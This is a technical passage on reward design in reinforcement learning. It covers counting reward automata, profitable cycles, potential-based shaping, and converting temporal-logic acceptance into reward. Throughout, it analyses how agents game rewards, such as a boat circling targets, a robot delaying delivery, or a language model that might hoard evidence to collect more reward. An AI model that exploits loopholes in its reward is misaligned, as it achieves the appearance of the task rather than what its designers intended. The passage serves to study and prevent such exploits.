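A finite machine also cannot count without limit. A machine with k nodes that reads the same event more than k times must visit some node twice, and from then on its state cannot distinguish the two counts. A chain of six nodes can reward the first five hits on a target, but no finite machine can reward exactly as many coffees as there were letters in the mailroom if the number of letters has no limit. Toro Icarte and colleagues acknowledge this limit and leave additional memory to future work.

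*Counting Reward Automata* (Bester, Rosman and colleagues, 2023) adds the memory as counters. A counting reward automaton has a finite set of nodes and a fixed number of counters holding non-negative whole numbers. Each transition may add or subtract a fixed amount from a counter. The transition function depends only on whether each counter is zero, not on its exact value. In the paper's running example, an agent must observe the letter A some number of times, then B once, then C as many times as it observed A. The automaton adds 1 to its counter for each A, changes node at B, and subtracts 1 for each C. When the counter reaches zero, the automaton gives a reward of 1 and the episode ends. Two non-terminal nodes and one counter are enough for any number of As.

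In a second task, an agent collects a random amount of mail, makes one coffee per item and delivers everything. The counting automaton has three non-terminal nodes and two counters however much mail there is, while the equivalent reward machine grows with the maximum amount of mail. Bester and colleagues also report that, averaged over 40 trials of a letter-counting task, their agent needed fewer interactions than agents with reward machines. Much of that advantage comes from training one automaton for all lengths of the task but a separate reward machine for each length.

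Counters shrink the automaton much more than they shrink the learning problem. Each state of the product now consists of an environment state, a node and a value for every counter. Bester and colleagues keep the product finite by capping the length of an episode. With 100 steps, two counters and increments of 1, the cap allows up to 10,000 combinations of counter values for each pair of environment state and node. For the n targets, a counting automaton needs only a single node and one counter per target, but the policy still has to distinguish 2ⁿ combinations, because each counter is zero until the agent first hits its target.

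Counters also weaken the guarantee. For example, suppose an automaton has a single node and adds 1 to a counter for each letter collected. While the counter is above zero, each coffee made gives a reward of 3 and subtracts 1 from the counter. The automaton's graph contains only self-loops, but if the mailroom refills, an agent that alternates between letters and coffee can collect a reward of 3 every round indefinitely. The proof above applies only if each combination of node and counter values counts as a separate node and no cycle among these nodes gives a reward.

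A simple graph search can determine whether some sequence of events would make a finite reward machine give reward forever, but no algorithm can do this for every counting automaton. This follows from the halting problem because, as Bester and colleagues point out, two counters are enough to simulate any Turing machine. Capping the episode length makes the total reward finite, but without further analysis of the particular automaton, the upper bound is the number of steps times the largest reward per step. The score in CoastRunners would also satisfy a bound of that kind.

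## Cycles inside the automaton that pay on every round

Many tasks need an automaton that can return to an earlier node. For example, a boat may have to race until the clock runs out, and a robot that drops a parcel has to pick it up again. The bound for automata without cycles does not cover these cases, but a cycle does harm only if the agent gains by going round it.

### Testing for a profitable cycle

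A positive cycle is a closed path through the automaton whose rewards add up to more than zero. If the automaton has none, a version of the earlier bound still holds. Any walk consists of a path that visits no node twice, plus some number of cycles. Removing a cycle whose rewards sum to zero or less cannot lower the total, so no walk collects more reward than the best path without repeated nodes. The same limit applies at every point along the walk, so it also holds with discounting. If the automaton can reach a positive cycle from its starting node, however, some sequence of events makes the undiscounted total arbitrarily large. The Bellman–Ford shortest-path algorithm detects such a cycle in time proportional to the number of nodes times the number of transitions.

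The agent can use the cycle only if the environment lets it cause the right events in the right order and then return to the same pair of environment state and node. Each step may also carry a penalty, so in a deterministic environment the test is whether the product contains a closed path whose total reward, including penalties, is above zero. If actions have random outcomes, the test uses the long-run average reward of a policy instead. Whether the gain from the cycle outweighs the reward for finishing depends on the discounting and the time limit, as in the lagoon example.

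A cycle that gives a positive net reward on every round is not necessarily a reward loop, because each round may do exactly what the designer wants. No graph algorithm can determine whether it does, since that depends on what the round achieves in the environment.

### Self-loops, steps back and resets

The shortest cycle that gives a reward on every round is a self-loop with a positive reward, like the one that automatic translation can produce for "eventually G". Adalat and Belardinelli (2025), in *Expressive Temporal Specifications for Reward Monitoring*, build automata of this kind, called reward monitors, from temporal-logic formulas about finite sequences. Their Boolean monitor gives a reward of 1 in accepting states and 0 in all others. One example requires event a, with event b at the same time or later. Once this has happened, the monitor gives 1 at every step until the episode ends.

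Their quantitative monitor outputs a degree of satisfaction between 0 and 1 at every step, instead of true or false. For "eventually p", it stores the highest value of p so far. Once an agent has brought p close to 1, it keeps receiving a reward close to 1, whatever it does next.

Both monitors therefore reward an agent for staying in the episode after it has satisfied the formula. With a discount factor of 0.99, a reward of 1 at every future step is worth 100, so the agent would move on to a further stage that ends the episode only if that stage gave a bonus of more than 100. Adalat and Belardinelli do not present this as a flaw, and a reward at every step suits some goals. One of their formulas for CartPole, for example, requires a cart to keep a pole balanced at every step. The difficulty arises with goals that the agent should reach and then move on from. The experiments do not test for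 this difficulty directly. They include three of DeepMind's safety gridworlds, but not Boat Race.

A two-node cycle yields repeated reward when the machine gives a reward for the transition forward and no penalty for the transition back. Suppose a machine gives a reward of 3 when a robot picks up a parcel, and returns to its first node with no reward when the robot drops it. The transition back correctly records that the robot no longer has the parcel. But if picking up and dropping take one time step each, and every time step carries a penalty of 1, the robot gains 1 per round by repeating only these two actions. Removing the transition back would stop this, but the machine's state would then still indicate that the robot was holding the parcel after it had dropped it.

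A reset creates longer cycles. Suppose a boat receives a reward of 3 at each of two checkpoints, and a collision sends the machine back to its starting node so that the boat can try again. If there is a wall beside checkpoint 1, the boat can collect the 3, hit the wall and collect the 3 again. The designer meant the collision as a setback, but the machine gives no penalty for it and makes the reward available again. The robot whose machine restarts at every visit to the dock can repeat rewards in the same way.

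### A boat race with many laps

The four-node machine for Boat Race works for any number of laps if the fourth arrow leads back to u₀ instead of to a terminal node. This is also a reset that makes old rewards available again. Each cycle gives a reward of 12, and a lap takes eight steps with a reward of −1 each, so the boat gains 4 per lap. Over 100 steps its total is 50, the same as under the original reward. A boat that keeps stepping on and off the first arrow tile still ends with −97, as it did with the one-lap machine.

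The fixed order alone does not force the boat to go clockwise. A boat on arrow 1 can reach arrow 2 in two steps. It can also go seven steps backwards, past arrow 2 to the corner before it, and then take one step clockwise onto arrow 2. The machine gives a reward of 3 either way, so after step penalties the short route earns 1 and the long one loses 5. A boat that always took the long route would complete the machine's cycle in 32 steps and go backwards round the track three times.

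A boat can also complete the cycle with no net progress. It takes three arrows going forward and reaches the fourth by going back the long way, for a total of 14 steps. This is a full reward loop, since the boat returns to the same cell and the machine to the same node. The boat collects 12 from the machine and loses 14 in step penalties. The table compares this loop with the shortest such loops for smaller machines. The two-node machine only checks that odd-numbered and even-numbered arrows alternate, and the one-node machine is the original reward.

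| Nodes | Steps in the cheapest round without progress | Reward from the machine | Net reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 3 | +1 |
| 2 | 6 | 6 | 0 |
| 4 | 14 | 12 | −2 |

More memory makes the loop longer, and the added step penalties make it lose reward overall. If the penalty were less than about 0.86 per step, the 14-step loop would earn a positive net reward even with four nodes. Racing would still be the better policy because it collects the same reward of 12 in eight steps, so the four-node machine at least breaks the tie between racing and looping. However, an agent that had only partly learned the task could still settle into a slow loop with a positive net reward, whereas it would have a reason to leave a loop that loses reward.

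### A cheetah rewarded for running back and forth

Toro Icarte and colleagues trained an agent on a task whose goal is to repeat a rewarded cycle. The agent controlled HalfCheetah, a simulated cheetah-like robot with six joints, which had to run from point A to point B and back as many times as possible in 1,000 steps. The reward machine has no terminal nodes and gives a reward of 1,000 for each completed lap. A small penalty at every step discourages large forces in the joints.

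The results depended on how the agent learned from the machine. With counterfactual experiences for reward machines (CRM), the agent also learns from each movement what the reward and next node would have been had the machine been in any other node. A run towards A therefore also teaches the agent how to reach A when that is the goal. At the end of training, this agent completed about 9 laps, averaged over 20 runs. The hierarchical method (HRM) learns one policy for each transition of the machine and another policy to choose among them. It reached about 6 laps, because each transition policy is trained only to reach the next point quickly. The HRM robot ran into A or B at full speed and overshot, while the CRM agent slowed down in time to turn. The underlying algorithm alone, given the machine's node as an input, did no better than random movement even after 30 million steps.

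In this task, no known shortcut lets the robot complete the cycle without covering the distance between the two points. The gap between 9 and 6 laps comes from how well the agents ran, not from an exploit. But Toro Icarte and colleagues were not looking for exploits, and their experiment did not include a second machine with an easier cycle to test whether these agents would find it.

### Taking the reward back on the way back

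If a step forward gives a reward, the designer can give an equal penalty for the step back. The bicycle agent that rode in circles received no such penalty. In *Learning to Drive a Bicycle Using Reinforcement Learning and Shaping* (Randløv and Alstrøm, 1998), the agent had to learn to balance and to reach a particular place at the same time. The reward for heading towards the goal was meant to help it learn to reach that place.

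In Klassen's small version of the problem, the fix assigns the four positions on the way to the goal potentials of 0, 3, 6 and 9, and adds the change in potential to each move's basic reward of −1. A forward move then earns 2 and a backward move loses 4. The round trip that used to gain 1 now loses 2, the same as it would with no extra reward.

With a discount factor γ, the shaping reward for a step from state s to state s′ is

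F(s, a, s′) = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s),

where Φ is the potential. The factor γ is there because the step back comes later and so counts for less. If Φ is 0 in one state and c in the next, the step forward earns γc. The step back costs c, but one step later, so its discounted cost is also γc. The two cancel.

Over n steps, the discounted shaping rewards add up to

(γΦ(s₁) − Φ(s₀)) + γ(γΦ(s₂) − Φ(s₁)) + … + γⁿ⁻¹(γΦ(sₙ) − Φ(sₙ₋₁)) = γⁿΦ(sₙ) − Φ(s₀).

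Every potential in between appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign, so only the two ends remain. If γ is below 1 and the episode never ends, the first term shrinks to zero and the total is −Φ(s₀). This total is the same for every policy, so the extra reward doesn't change the differences in return between policies. The best policy therefore remains best, and a nearly optimal policy remains nearly optimal.

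Ng, Harada and Russell proved this in 1999. They also proved a converse, that any shaping reward without this form makes the wrong policy optimal for some environment and original reward. The converse matters to a designer who does not know the environment in advance. A shaping reward of another form may still be harmless in a particular environment.

Toro Icarte and colleagues apply the same formula to an automaton by giving each node a potential. This solves the parcel and collision problems, since a drop or a reset now subtracts the reward given for the earlier steps. In the many-lap race, however, it would also cancel the reward for laps, as a potential based on the boat's position would. It can guide the agent through a lap, but the reward for completing one has to be added separately.

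### When every loop must earn exactly zero

The converse of the 1999 theorem concerns optimal policies, while a more recent result starts from the loops themselves. *ViStep-RL* (Chen, Qin and colleagues, 2026) trains models to work through series of images. The model looks at an image, stores what it finds, and retrieves it when a later question depends on it. Each task is a graph of subgoals without cycles, and a program checks which subgoals the model has backed with valid evidence. Progress is a number between 0 and 1, roughly the share of subgoals that pass. It can fall, because a corrupted or deleted record cancels every subgoal that relied on it. The record of progress can therefore return to an earlier state, even though the task graph has no cycles.

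Let F(φ, ψ) be the reward when progress moves from φ to ψ. Chen and colleagues call F loop-neutral if the rewards add up to zero along every sequence of progress values that ends where it began. They prove that F is loop-neutral exactly when

F(φ, ψ) = h(ψ) − h(φ)

for some function h. In one direction, this is the telescoping sum without discounting: the total around a loop is h at the end minus h at the start, which is zero. For the other direction, suppose that F is loop-neutral and define h(x) as F(0, x).

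1. The loop from 0 to 0 earns nothing, so F(0, 0) = 0.
2. The loop from 0 to x and back earns nothing, so F(x, 0) = −h(x).
3. The loop from 0 to φ, on to ψ and back to 0 earns nothing, so h(φ) + F(φ, ψ) − h(ψ) = 0.

Rearranging the last equation gives the formula. The proof applies to any reward that depends only on progress before and after a step, because it uses nothing specific to images or language models.

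A reward can violate loop-neutrality without giving a positive total for any cycle, although Chen and colleagues claim otherwise. For example, a constant reward of −1 per step violates it because every loop has a negative total. Loop-neutrality is therefore sufficient to prevent cycles with positive total reward, but stricter than necessary. Their own training reward is stricter still, because it subtracts a penalty for every mistaken action. A model that loses a piece of evidence and then regains it makes no net progress and is still penalized for its mistakes.

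They compare this difference reward with a cumulative one, which gives the current level of progress at every step. For example, a task might have five equally weighted subgoals, the last of which is the answer, and a limit of 32 actions. Under the cumulative reward, a model that completes the first four subgoals in its first action, then keeps that progress but never answers, collects 0.8 × 32 = 25.6. A model that makes steady progress and answers with its last action collects only 16.5. The difference reward gives them 0.8 and 1, correctly ranking the second model higher. The comparison is somewhat unfair to the cumulative reward, since the first model is also far quicker. If that model answered at step 2 and the rewards continued, it would collect 31.8. If answering ended the episode, it would collect only 1.8, so it would do much better not to answer.

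The experiment is consistent with the theory, but the effect is modest. Chen and colleagues trained versions of a 3-billion-parameter model with different rewards but equal budgets. The difference reward led to full completion in 25.8 percent of 500 test episodes, compared with 22.6 percent for the cumulative reward and 23.8 percent for no progress reward, so the cumulative reward appears to have been slightly worse than none. The 95 percent interval for the difference reward's gain over the cumulative reward is 1.0 to 5.6 points, but it reflects only the choice of test episodes, not the variation between training runs. Completion rates also cannot show whether the models trained on the cumulative reward held on to their evidence to collect more reward, as the theory predicts, or did worse for some other reason.

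### Waiting for the coffee

The guarantee depends on both ends of the telescoping sum. Toro Icarte and colleagues illustrate their shaping method with a task in which an agent fetches coffee and delivers it to an office without stepping on any decorations. The machine has one node for before the agent has the coffee and one for after. Delivering the coffee earns a reward of 1 and ends the episode, while stepping on a decoration ends it with no reward. With γ = 0.9, the two nodes have potentials of −0.9 and −1, and every terminal node has a potential of 0.

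Because the potentials are negative, the agent earns a reward for staying in the same automaton state. A step that leaves the agent without coffee gives 0.9 × (−0.9) + 0.9 = 0.09, and a step spent holding the coffee gives 0.1. The step that picks up the coffee gives 0, and delivery gives 2, half of it from shaping. The shaped machine therefore has two self-loops with positive rewards, which the test for cycles with positive total reward would flag.

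These cycles are harmless if the agent discounts with the same γ as the shaping formula. Waiting forever earns a discounted total of 0.09 / (1 − 0.9) = 0.9. An agent that delivers at step 10 earns the same 0.9 from shaping plus 0.9⁹ ≈ 0.39 for the delivery, or about 1.29. If the rewards are added up without discounting, waiting earns more than delivering. The table assumes that an episode lasts at most 100 steps and that an agent that fetches the coffee does so at step 5.

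| Behaviour | Discounted, γ = 0.9 | Plain sum |
|---|---|---|
| Wait without coffee | 0.90 | 9.00 |
| Break a decoration at step 1 | 0.90 | 0.90 |
| Fetch the coffee and deliver at step 10 | 1.29 | 2.76 |
| Fetch the coffee and never deliver | 0.90 | 9.86 |
| Fetch the coffee and deliver at step 100 | 0.90 | 11.76 |

If rewards are summed without discounting, the agent does best by holding the coffee until the last possible moment. A much smaller change also makes waiting better than delivering. If the agent learns with γ = 0.99 and the shaping rewards stay the same, waiting forever is worth 9, while delivering at step 10 is worth only about 2.56. The designer can keep the same potentials and avoid this problem by using the agent's own discount factor in the shaping formula. The self-loops would then give only about 0.01 per step at γ = 0.99 and nothing at γ = 1.

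Toro Icarte and colleagues point out the odd result that breaking a decoration earns a positive shaping reward, 0.9 without the coffee and 1.0 with it. The theorem requires all endings to have the same potential, so the method cannot give bad endings a lower potential than good ones. The reward only offsets the negative potential the agent started with. Breaking a decoration is worth 0.9 in total, no more than waiting forever, and both are worth nothing in the original task.

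This equality fails if a time limit cuts the episode short. Suppose the limit is 20 steps and the agent cannot deliver in time. Waiting is then worth 0.9 × (1 − 0.9²⁰) ≈ 0.79, because the episode stops before the agent has received the full 0.9. Breaking a decoration is still worth 0.9, so the shaped reward now favours deliberate failure, even with the right discount factor. This happens because the cut leaves the term γⁿΦ(sₙ) in the telescoping sum, and this term depends on the agent's state at that point. The designer can remove the term by setting the potential to zero at the time limit, so that the last step supplies the remaining shaping reward. Alternatively, the learning algorithm can treat the limit as an interruption and keep estimating the rewards that would have followed.

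Without discounting, the conditions are stricter. According to Klassen's slides, every policy must eventually reach an end state with probability 1, the agent must earn no reward after that, and the end state must have a potential of zero. A bicycle that can circle forever does not meet the first condition. *ViStep-RL* deliberately does not set the final potential to zero, because the difference in progress is the entire reward for its task and the model's reward should depend on its progress at the end.

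Even when all the conditions hold, the theorem concerns only which policies are optimal, not how easily an agent finds them. In gridworld experiments by Toro Icarte and colleagues, shaping sped up ordinary Q-learning and CRM but made HRM worse. In their simulation with moving balls, where one network had to learn ten tasks, shaping lowered the performance of every method they tried.

In an endless, undiscounted task, such as a boat race that never stops, the total reward is usually infinite, so designers compare average rewards per step instead. The shaping rewards over n steps add up to Φ(sₙ) − Φ(s₀). If the potential is bounded, this sum divided by n approaches zero as n grows, so the agent cannot raise its average by waiting. In *Temporal-Logic-Based Reward Shaping for Continuing Learning Tasks*, Jiang, Bharadwaj and colleagues (2020) developed a shaping method for this setting that uses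 a program to derive the extra reward from a temporal-logic formula. They proved that, under standard assumptions, the agent can still recover the optimal policy for the original reward. On three continuing tasks, shaping sped up learning, and the final policies performed no worse than those of the relevant comparison methods.

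## Accepting loops in automata for tasks that never end

A robot that patrols a building indefinitely never finishes its task, so any finite automaton that rewards every round must contain a cycle. In the reward machines described so far, designers set the rewards on such cycles by hand. With linear temporal logic (LTL), the designer instead writes a condition on the whole infinite sequence of events, and a program translates that condition into an automaton that accepts the sequences satisfying it. A learning algorithm needs numerical rewards, so another rule must convert acceptance into reward. Repeated reward collection can return at either stage, because an unwanted loop may satisfy the LTL condition, or the conversion may give more reward to a short loop that often fails than to a longer one that never fails.

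### Two formulas for the boat

LTL formulas combine events using "not", "and", "or" and a few operators for time. X p means that p holds at the next step. The formula p U q ("p until q") means that q holds now or at some later step, and p holds at every step before then. F p ("eventually p") is short for "true U p", and G p ("always p") means that p holds now and at every later step. G F p means that at every step, p holds then or later, so p holds infinitely often. F G p means that from some step on, p always holds.

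In CoastRunners, the choice of formula determines what the boat must do. G F hit requires it to hit targets infinitely often, while F finish requires it to eventually finish the race.

A Büchi automaton checks such conditions using marked transitions or marked nodes. The version in *Omega-Regular Objectives in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (Hahn, Perez and colleagues, 2018) marks transitions and accepts an infinite run if the run crosses marked transitions infinitely often. The automaton for G F hit needs only one node with two self-loops, a marked one for steps with a hit and an unmarked one for all other steps. The automaton for F finish has two nodes. It remains in the first until the boat finishes and then stays in the second, whose self-loop is marked.

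The boat in the lagoon crosses the marked self-loop of the G F hit automaton three times per circuit, forever, so the automaton accepts its run. The F finish automaton never leaves its first node, so it rejects the same run. If the designer writes G F hit, the circling boat satisfies the specification with certainty, and no way of converting the formula into reward can make circling count as a failure. The formula has the same defect as the single-node reward machine, which rewards every hit and keeps no record of earlier ones.

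A finite automaton has only finitely many marked transitions, so an accepted run must cross at least one of them infinitely often. Each return to that transition completes a cycle, called an accepting loop. If every marked transition gives a positive reward and nothing else gives a penalty, every accepting loop has a positive total reward, and the test for profitable cycles will flag it.

### Letting the agent guess

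Some conditions, such as F G dock, need a more complicated automaton. F G dock requires a robot to reach its dock at some point and stay there. An automaton with exactly one successor for every node and event cannot express this with marked transitions, because it would have to recognise the robot's last departure, which depends on the future. A nondeterministic automaton can guess which departure is the last, but if guessing is unrestricted, an agent may need to know the future to make the right choices.

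Limit-deterministic Büchi automata restrict the guessing. They have an initial part without marked transitions and a final part in which every event leads to exactly one node. *Eventual Discounting Temporal Logic Counterfactual Experience Replay* (Voloshin, Verma and Yue, 2023) gives a three-node example for a formula of the same form as F G dock. The automaton waits in node 0 until the agent chooses to jump to node 1, the accepting node. It stays there as long as the robot is at the dock. If the robot leaves the dock, the automaton moves to node 2, which has no exit.

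In the product, the jump is an extra action that changes the automaton's node without changing the environment. By taking it, the agent in effect commits to staying from then on, and the automaton enforces that commitment. Limit-deterministic automata can express every LTL formula and, more broadly, every omega-regular condition, meaning any condition that a Büchi automaton can express.

### The sure patrol and the risky one

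The obvious way to convert acceptance into reward is to pay 1 for each marked transition and discount by elapsed time. Suppose that a robot can choose between two patrols, each with one marked transition at the end of a round. The safe patrol takes 20 steps per round and never fails. The risky one takes 10 steps, but the robot must first get past a hazard that destroys it with probability 0.2. If it survives, it is safe from then on. With γ = 0.99 and an undiscounted first step, the two are worth

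safe: γ¹⁹ / (1 − γ²⁰) ≈ 4.54

risky: 0.8 × γ⁹ / (1 − γ¹⁰) ≈ 7.64.

The safe patrol satisfies "complete rounds infinitely often" with probability 1 and the risky one with probability 0.8, yet an agent that maximises reward chooses the risky one. It would do so even if the survival probability were only 0.48. The two patrols have equal value when the survival probability is γ¹⁰ / (1 + γ¹⁰), which is always below one half, so no discount factor makes the agent choose the safe patrol when that probability is 0.8. Maximising average reward per step also favours the risky patrol, which averages 0.08 against 0.05 for the safe one.

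Hahn and colleagues (2023) gave a version of this problem in which a robot patrols the four corner rooms of an office. An electrical wire hangs across the path between rooms A and B. The robot can reach B through D and C and then retrace its steps. It can also try to fix the wire, which disables the robot with probability 1/5 but otherwise opens a simple circuit of the four rooms. A reward for every completed round favours fixing the wire. If all the paths between neighbouring rooms are equally long, the safe round covers six of them and the short round four. The average reward per path is then 1/6 for the safe robot and 0.8/4 = 1/5 for the robot that tries to fix the wire.

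Each round of the short circuit is a genuine patrol, so this is not strictly a reward loop. The error arises because the reward measures how often the agent succeeds, which lets more frequent rounds make up for a chance that the rounds stop for good. The formula requires only that the agent keep succeeding.

### An earlier conversion and its counterexamples

The office example adapts an objection to a method that Sadigh and colleagues published in 2014, one of the first for learning from LTL. They used a Rabin automaton, which is fully deterministic but has a more complicated acceptance condition. The automaton has pairs of transition sets (B, G), and it accepts a run if, for at least one pair, the run takes transitions in B only finitely often and transitions in G infinitely often. Their method turns each pair into a separate reward function that penalizes transitions in B and rewards those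 in G. They claimed that if some policy satisfies the formula with probability 1, then for some pair, with a large enough penalty and a discount factor close enough to 1, every optimal policy under that pair's reward function does too.

Hahn and colleagues gave two counterexamples in 2018. In one, a robot starts in a corner of a two-by-two grid. It may settle in either neighbouring cell but must avoid the opposite corner. Each move takes it to the other cell in its row with probability p and otherwise to the other cell in its column. Moving once and then resting satisfies the formula with certainty. But each Rabin pair covers only one of the two permitted cells, so a robot pursuing a single pair leaves the other cell if it lands there, and may end up in the forbidden corner. Its chance of success is at most 1/(2 − p) with one pair and 1/(1 + p) with the other, and both bounds equal 2/3 when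 p = 1/2.

The other counterexample needs only one pair with an empty B, which is an ordinary Büchi condition. As with the two patrols, the agent chooses between a safe action and a risky one that collects reward more often. An agent that maximizes average reward takes the risky action whenever that action's chance of success exceeds one half. A Büchi automaton therefore removes the need to choose a pair, but the agent still prefers short loops.

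Voloshin and colleagues use a similar example. The safe action leads to an accepting node that recurs every two steps, and the risky action leads with probability α to one that recurs at every step. Their discounted values are 1/(1 − γ²) and α/(1 − γ), so the risky action is better only when α exceeds 1/(1 + γ). Voloshin and colleagues write that it is better under every discount factor once α is above one half, but with α = 0.8, an agent with γ below 0.25 would choose the safe action. A discount factor that low would make almost any longer task impossible to learn, so the error matters little in practice.

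### Discounting by rounds

Hahn and colleagues remove the preference for short loops by adding a sink state t to the product, so that a loop's value no longer depends on its length. Whenever the agent crosses a marked transition, it moves to t with probability 1 − ζ and stays there; otherwise it continues as before. The only reward is for reaching t. If a run would otherwise cross marked transitions forever, it reaches t with probability 1, however long its loops are. The safe patrol is therefore worth 1 and the risky one 0.8, which are exactly their probabilities of satisfying the formula.

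However, the reward arrives late. With ζ = 0.99, the safe robot completes 100 rounds on average before it exits, which takes 2,000 steps. In *Reward Shaping for Reinforcement Learning with Omega-Regular Objectives*, Hahn, Perez and colleagues (2020) therefore keep the random exit but give a reward of 1 at every marked transition until the agent leaves. The expected total reward is the probability of reaching the sink divided by 1 − ζ, so the ranking of policies stays the same.

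They then remove the exit altogether. An agent that has crossed i marked transitions would still be in the game with probability ζⁱ, so a reward of ζⁱ for the next crossing has the same expected value. The agent discounts only when it has just earned a reward, and the steps in between cost nothing. Voloshin and colleagues proposed this rule for marked nodes in 2023 under the name eventual discounting. If bₜ is the automaton's node at step t, they maximise the expected value of

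Σᵢ Γᵢ · 1[bᵢ is accepting], where Γᵢ = γᵏ and k is the number of accepting visits before step i.

With γ = 0.99, the safe patrol earns 1 + 0.99 + 0.99² + … = 100 and the risky one 0.8 × 100 = 80.

In 2019, Bozkurt and colleagues proposed a related method that uses two discount factors that depend on the state. Hahn and colleagues point out that these factors cannot be chosen independently, as the patrol example illustrates. Suppose the agent discounts by 0.99 after a marked transition and by a factor closer to 1 after every other step. If the second factor is 0.999, a 20-step round still loses so much more value than a 10-step round that the agent takes the risk. If it is 0.9999, the agent chooses the safe patrol.

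| Conversion of acceptance into reward | Safe patrol | Risky patrol |
|---|---|---|
| Discount of 0.99 per step | 4.54 | 7.64 |
| Average reward per step | 0.05 | 0.08 |
| 0.99 after marked transitions, 0.999 otherwise | 34.3 | 42.0 |
| 0.99 after marked transitions, 0.9999 otherwise | 84.0 | 73.4 |
| Eventual discounting, 0.99 | 100 | 80 |
| Random exit, chance of reaching the sink | 1 | 0.8 |

The random exit works only if the learning algorithm does not also discount by time. Suppose the agent receives a reward of 1 on reaching the sink, with ζ = 0.99, and the algorithm also applies the usual discount of 0.99 per step. The safe patrol is then worth about 0.043 and the risky one about 0.070, so the agent again prefers the risky one.

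Removing the time discount also makes learning less reliable. Q-learning estimates a state's value partly from its estimate for the next state. When a step has no reward or discount, it copies the next state's estimate back. In a cycle with no marked transitions, the estimates can therefore agree with each other at any value, and if they start too high, nothing in the cycle lowers them. A second discount factor slightly below 1 lowers them, which is a reason to keep two discount factors.

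### Temporary loops that look like success

Eventual discounting does not measure the probability of success exactly, because a run that eventually fails may visit accepting nodes many times first. If n is the number of these visits, the failed run earns (1 − γⁿ)/(1 − γ). With P for the probability that a policy satisfies the formula, its value V is therefore given by

(1 − γ)V = P + (1 − P) × (average of 1 − γⁿ over the failed runs).

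The second term is reward for repetition that does not last. For example, a robot can take a route where it completes exactly 100 rounds before the floor collapses, or a route that has a one-half chance of blocking it before its first round and otherwise lets it patrol forever. With γ = 0.99, the first route is worth 63.4 and the second 50, so the agent chooses the route that is certain to fail. With γ = 0.999, the first is worth about 95 and the second 500, so it chooses the second.

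Hahn and colleagues prove that their random exit gives the right answer if ζ is close enough to 1. The probability of reaching the sink is at least the probability of success and exceeds it by at most (1 − ζ)f, where f is the expected number of marked transitions before the run settles into its final set of states. So ζ is close enough to 1 if (1 − ζ) times the largest f over all policies is smaller than δ, the gap between the best policy's chance of success and the next best. For the two routes, f is 100 and δ is 0.5, so any ζ above 0.995 is safe. An exact calculation gives a threshold of about 0.993.

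Both f and δ are properties of the environment the agent is supposed to explore. The designer of the boat race had a similar difficulty with the finishing bonus, which had to outweigh the best loop on the course. Here the designer has to know how long a loop can go on before it fails.

One exception is a formula that some policy can satisfy with probability 1. In theory, every ζ between 0 and 1 then works, because only a policy that is certain to succeed is certain to reach the sink. An experiment by Hahn and colleagues shows that a learning algorithm can still fail when ζ is low. The agent chose between two chains of states. One had marked transitions all along it but ended in failure, while the other had none until the end, where it led to success. They ran Q-learning five times for each value of ζ, with 20,000 episodes of 80 steps per run. At low values, the algorithm rated both chains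 as equally good, and a policy that mixed them succeeded half the time. The ratings matched because an agent on the failing chain almost always reached the sink before the end. With ζ = 0.5, an agent that crosses 20 marked transitions misses the sink less than once in a million attempts. The estimate for the failing chain dropped to its true value of 0 only at ζ = 0.9999.

Voloshin and colleagues give a similar guarantee. The policy that eventual discounting selects has a chance of success within 2 log(1/γ) × m of the best possible, where m is the largest expected number of accepting visits in failed runs under any policy. With the doomed route and γ = 0.99, this bound is about 2, which is uninformative because two probabilities can differ by at most 1. In finite environments m is finite, but in continuous ones it may be infinite. They argue that computers have finite precision and so can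 represent only finitely many policies. Even if this makes m finite, m may be too large for any practical discount factor to give a useful bound.

### Slow loops and endless waiting

Ignoring time makes looping as good as racing in the many-lap boat race. With the four-node machine, only the step penalties made the 14-step loop without net progress lose reward. If the designer instead marks the machine's last transition and requires only that this transition occur infinitely often, a looping boat and a racing boat both satisfy the condition with probability 1, and both have a value of 100 under eventual discounting with γ = 0.99.

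Racing and looping are therefore tied again, although the loop is now longer. The designer can break the tie by adding "and never move backwards" to the formula, if the labelling function marks backward moves. No choice of discount factor can replace this added requirement.

An agent without time pressure may also put off its task forever. Hahn and colleagues describe a product with a single state and two actions, one a marked self-loop and the other unmarked. Both actions have a value of 1, because the agent can still succeed with certainty after a wasted step. A policy that always chooses the unmarked action never succeeds, even though each choice looks optimal. Their software therefore picks at random among the actions with the highest value, so the agent keeps taking the marked action now and then.

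### Rewarding each target once until all have had their turn

Many patrols have several places to visit. *Reinforcement Learning of Control Policy for Linear Temporal Logic Specifications* (Oura, Sakakibara and Ushio, 2020) uses a formula that requires event a infinitely often, event b infinitely often, and event c never. A generalised Büchi automaton handles this with one accepting set for a and another for b, and a run must visit both infinitely often to be accepted. If every visit to either set gives a reward, an agent can enter a reward loop, staying near a and collecting rewards forever without going to b.

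Hasanbeig, Abate and Kroening (2019), in *Certified Reinforcement Learning with Logic Guidance*, prevent this with an accepting frontier, which is a list of the sets that can still give a reward. It starts with all the accepting sets F₁, …, F_f. When the automaton enters a node in a listed set, the agent receives a positive reward and the set is removed from the list. Once the last remaining set F_j has given its reward, the list is reset to all the sets except F_j. An agent that stays near a therefore collects only one reward there and must go to b for the next.

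With two or more separate sets, this rule allows endless reward only if the agent keeps returning to all of them. The list restarts only after the agent has visited every set on it, and any set left out of one restart returns to the list at the next. Taken literally, however, the rule fails for an ordinary Büchi automaton, which has only one set. The list is empty after the first visit and stays empty, so an implementation has to put the set back.

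The list is also a memory, and the agent needs to know what is in it. Hasanbeig and colleagues argue that the automaton's current node already determines the list. The formula with a and b is evidence against this, because Oura and colleagues translate it into an automaton with only one node besides the trap for c. The automaton is in that node both before and after a visit to a, although the next visit to a gives a reward in only one of the two cases. Their automaton marks transitions instead of nodes, but an automaton with marked nodes has the same problem if it returns to its starting node after a visit to a.

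Oura and colleagues therefore add a vector of zeros and ones to the automaton, with one entry for each accepting set. Visiting a set changes its entry to 1, and when all the entries are 1, they return to 0. They prove that the enlarged automaton accepts the same sequences as the original. With n sets it needs up to 2ⁿ − 1 copies of each node, a growth similar to that of the machine that tracked every target the boat had hit. A designer can avoid this growth by fixing the order of the visits, as in the boat race, but the agent then gets no reward for reaching a useful place out of order.

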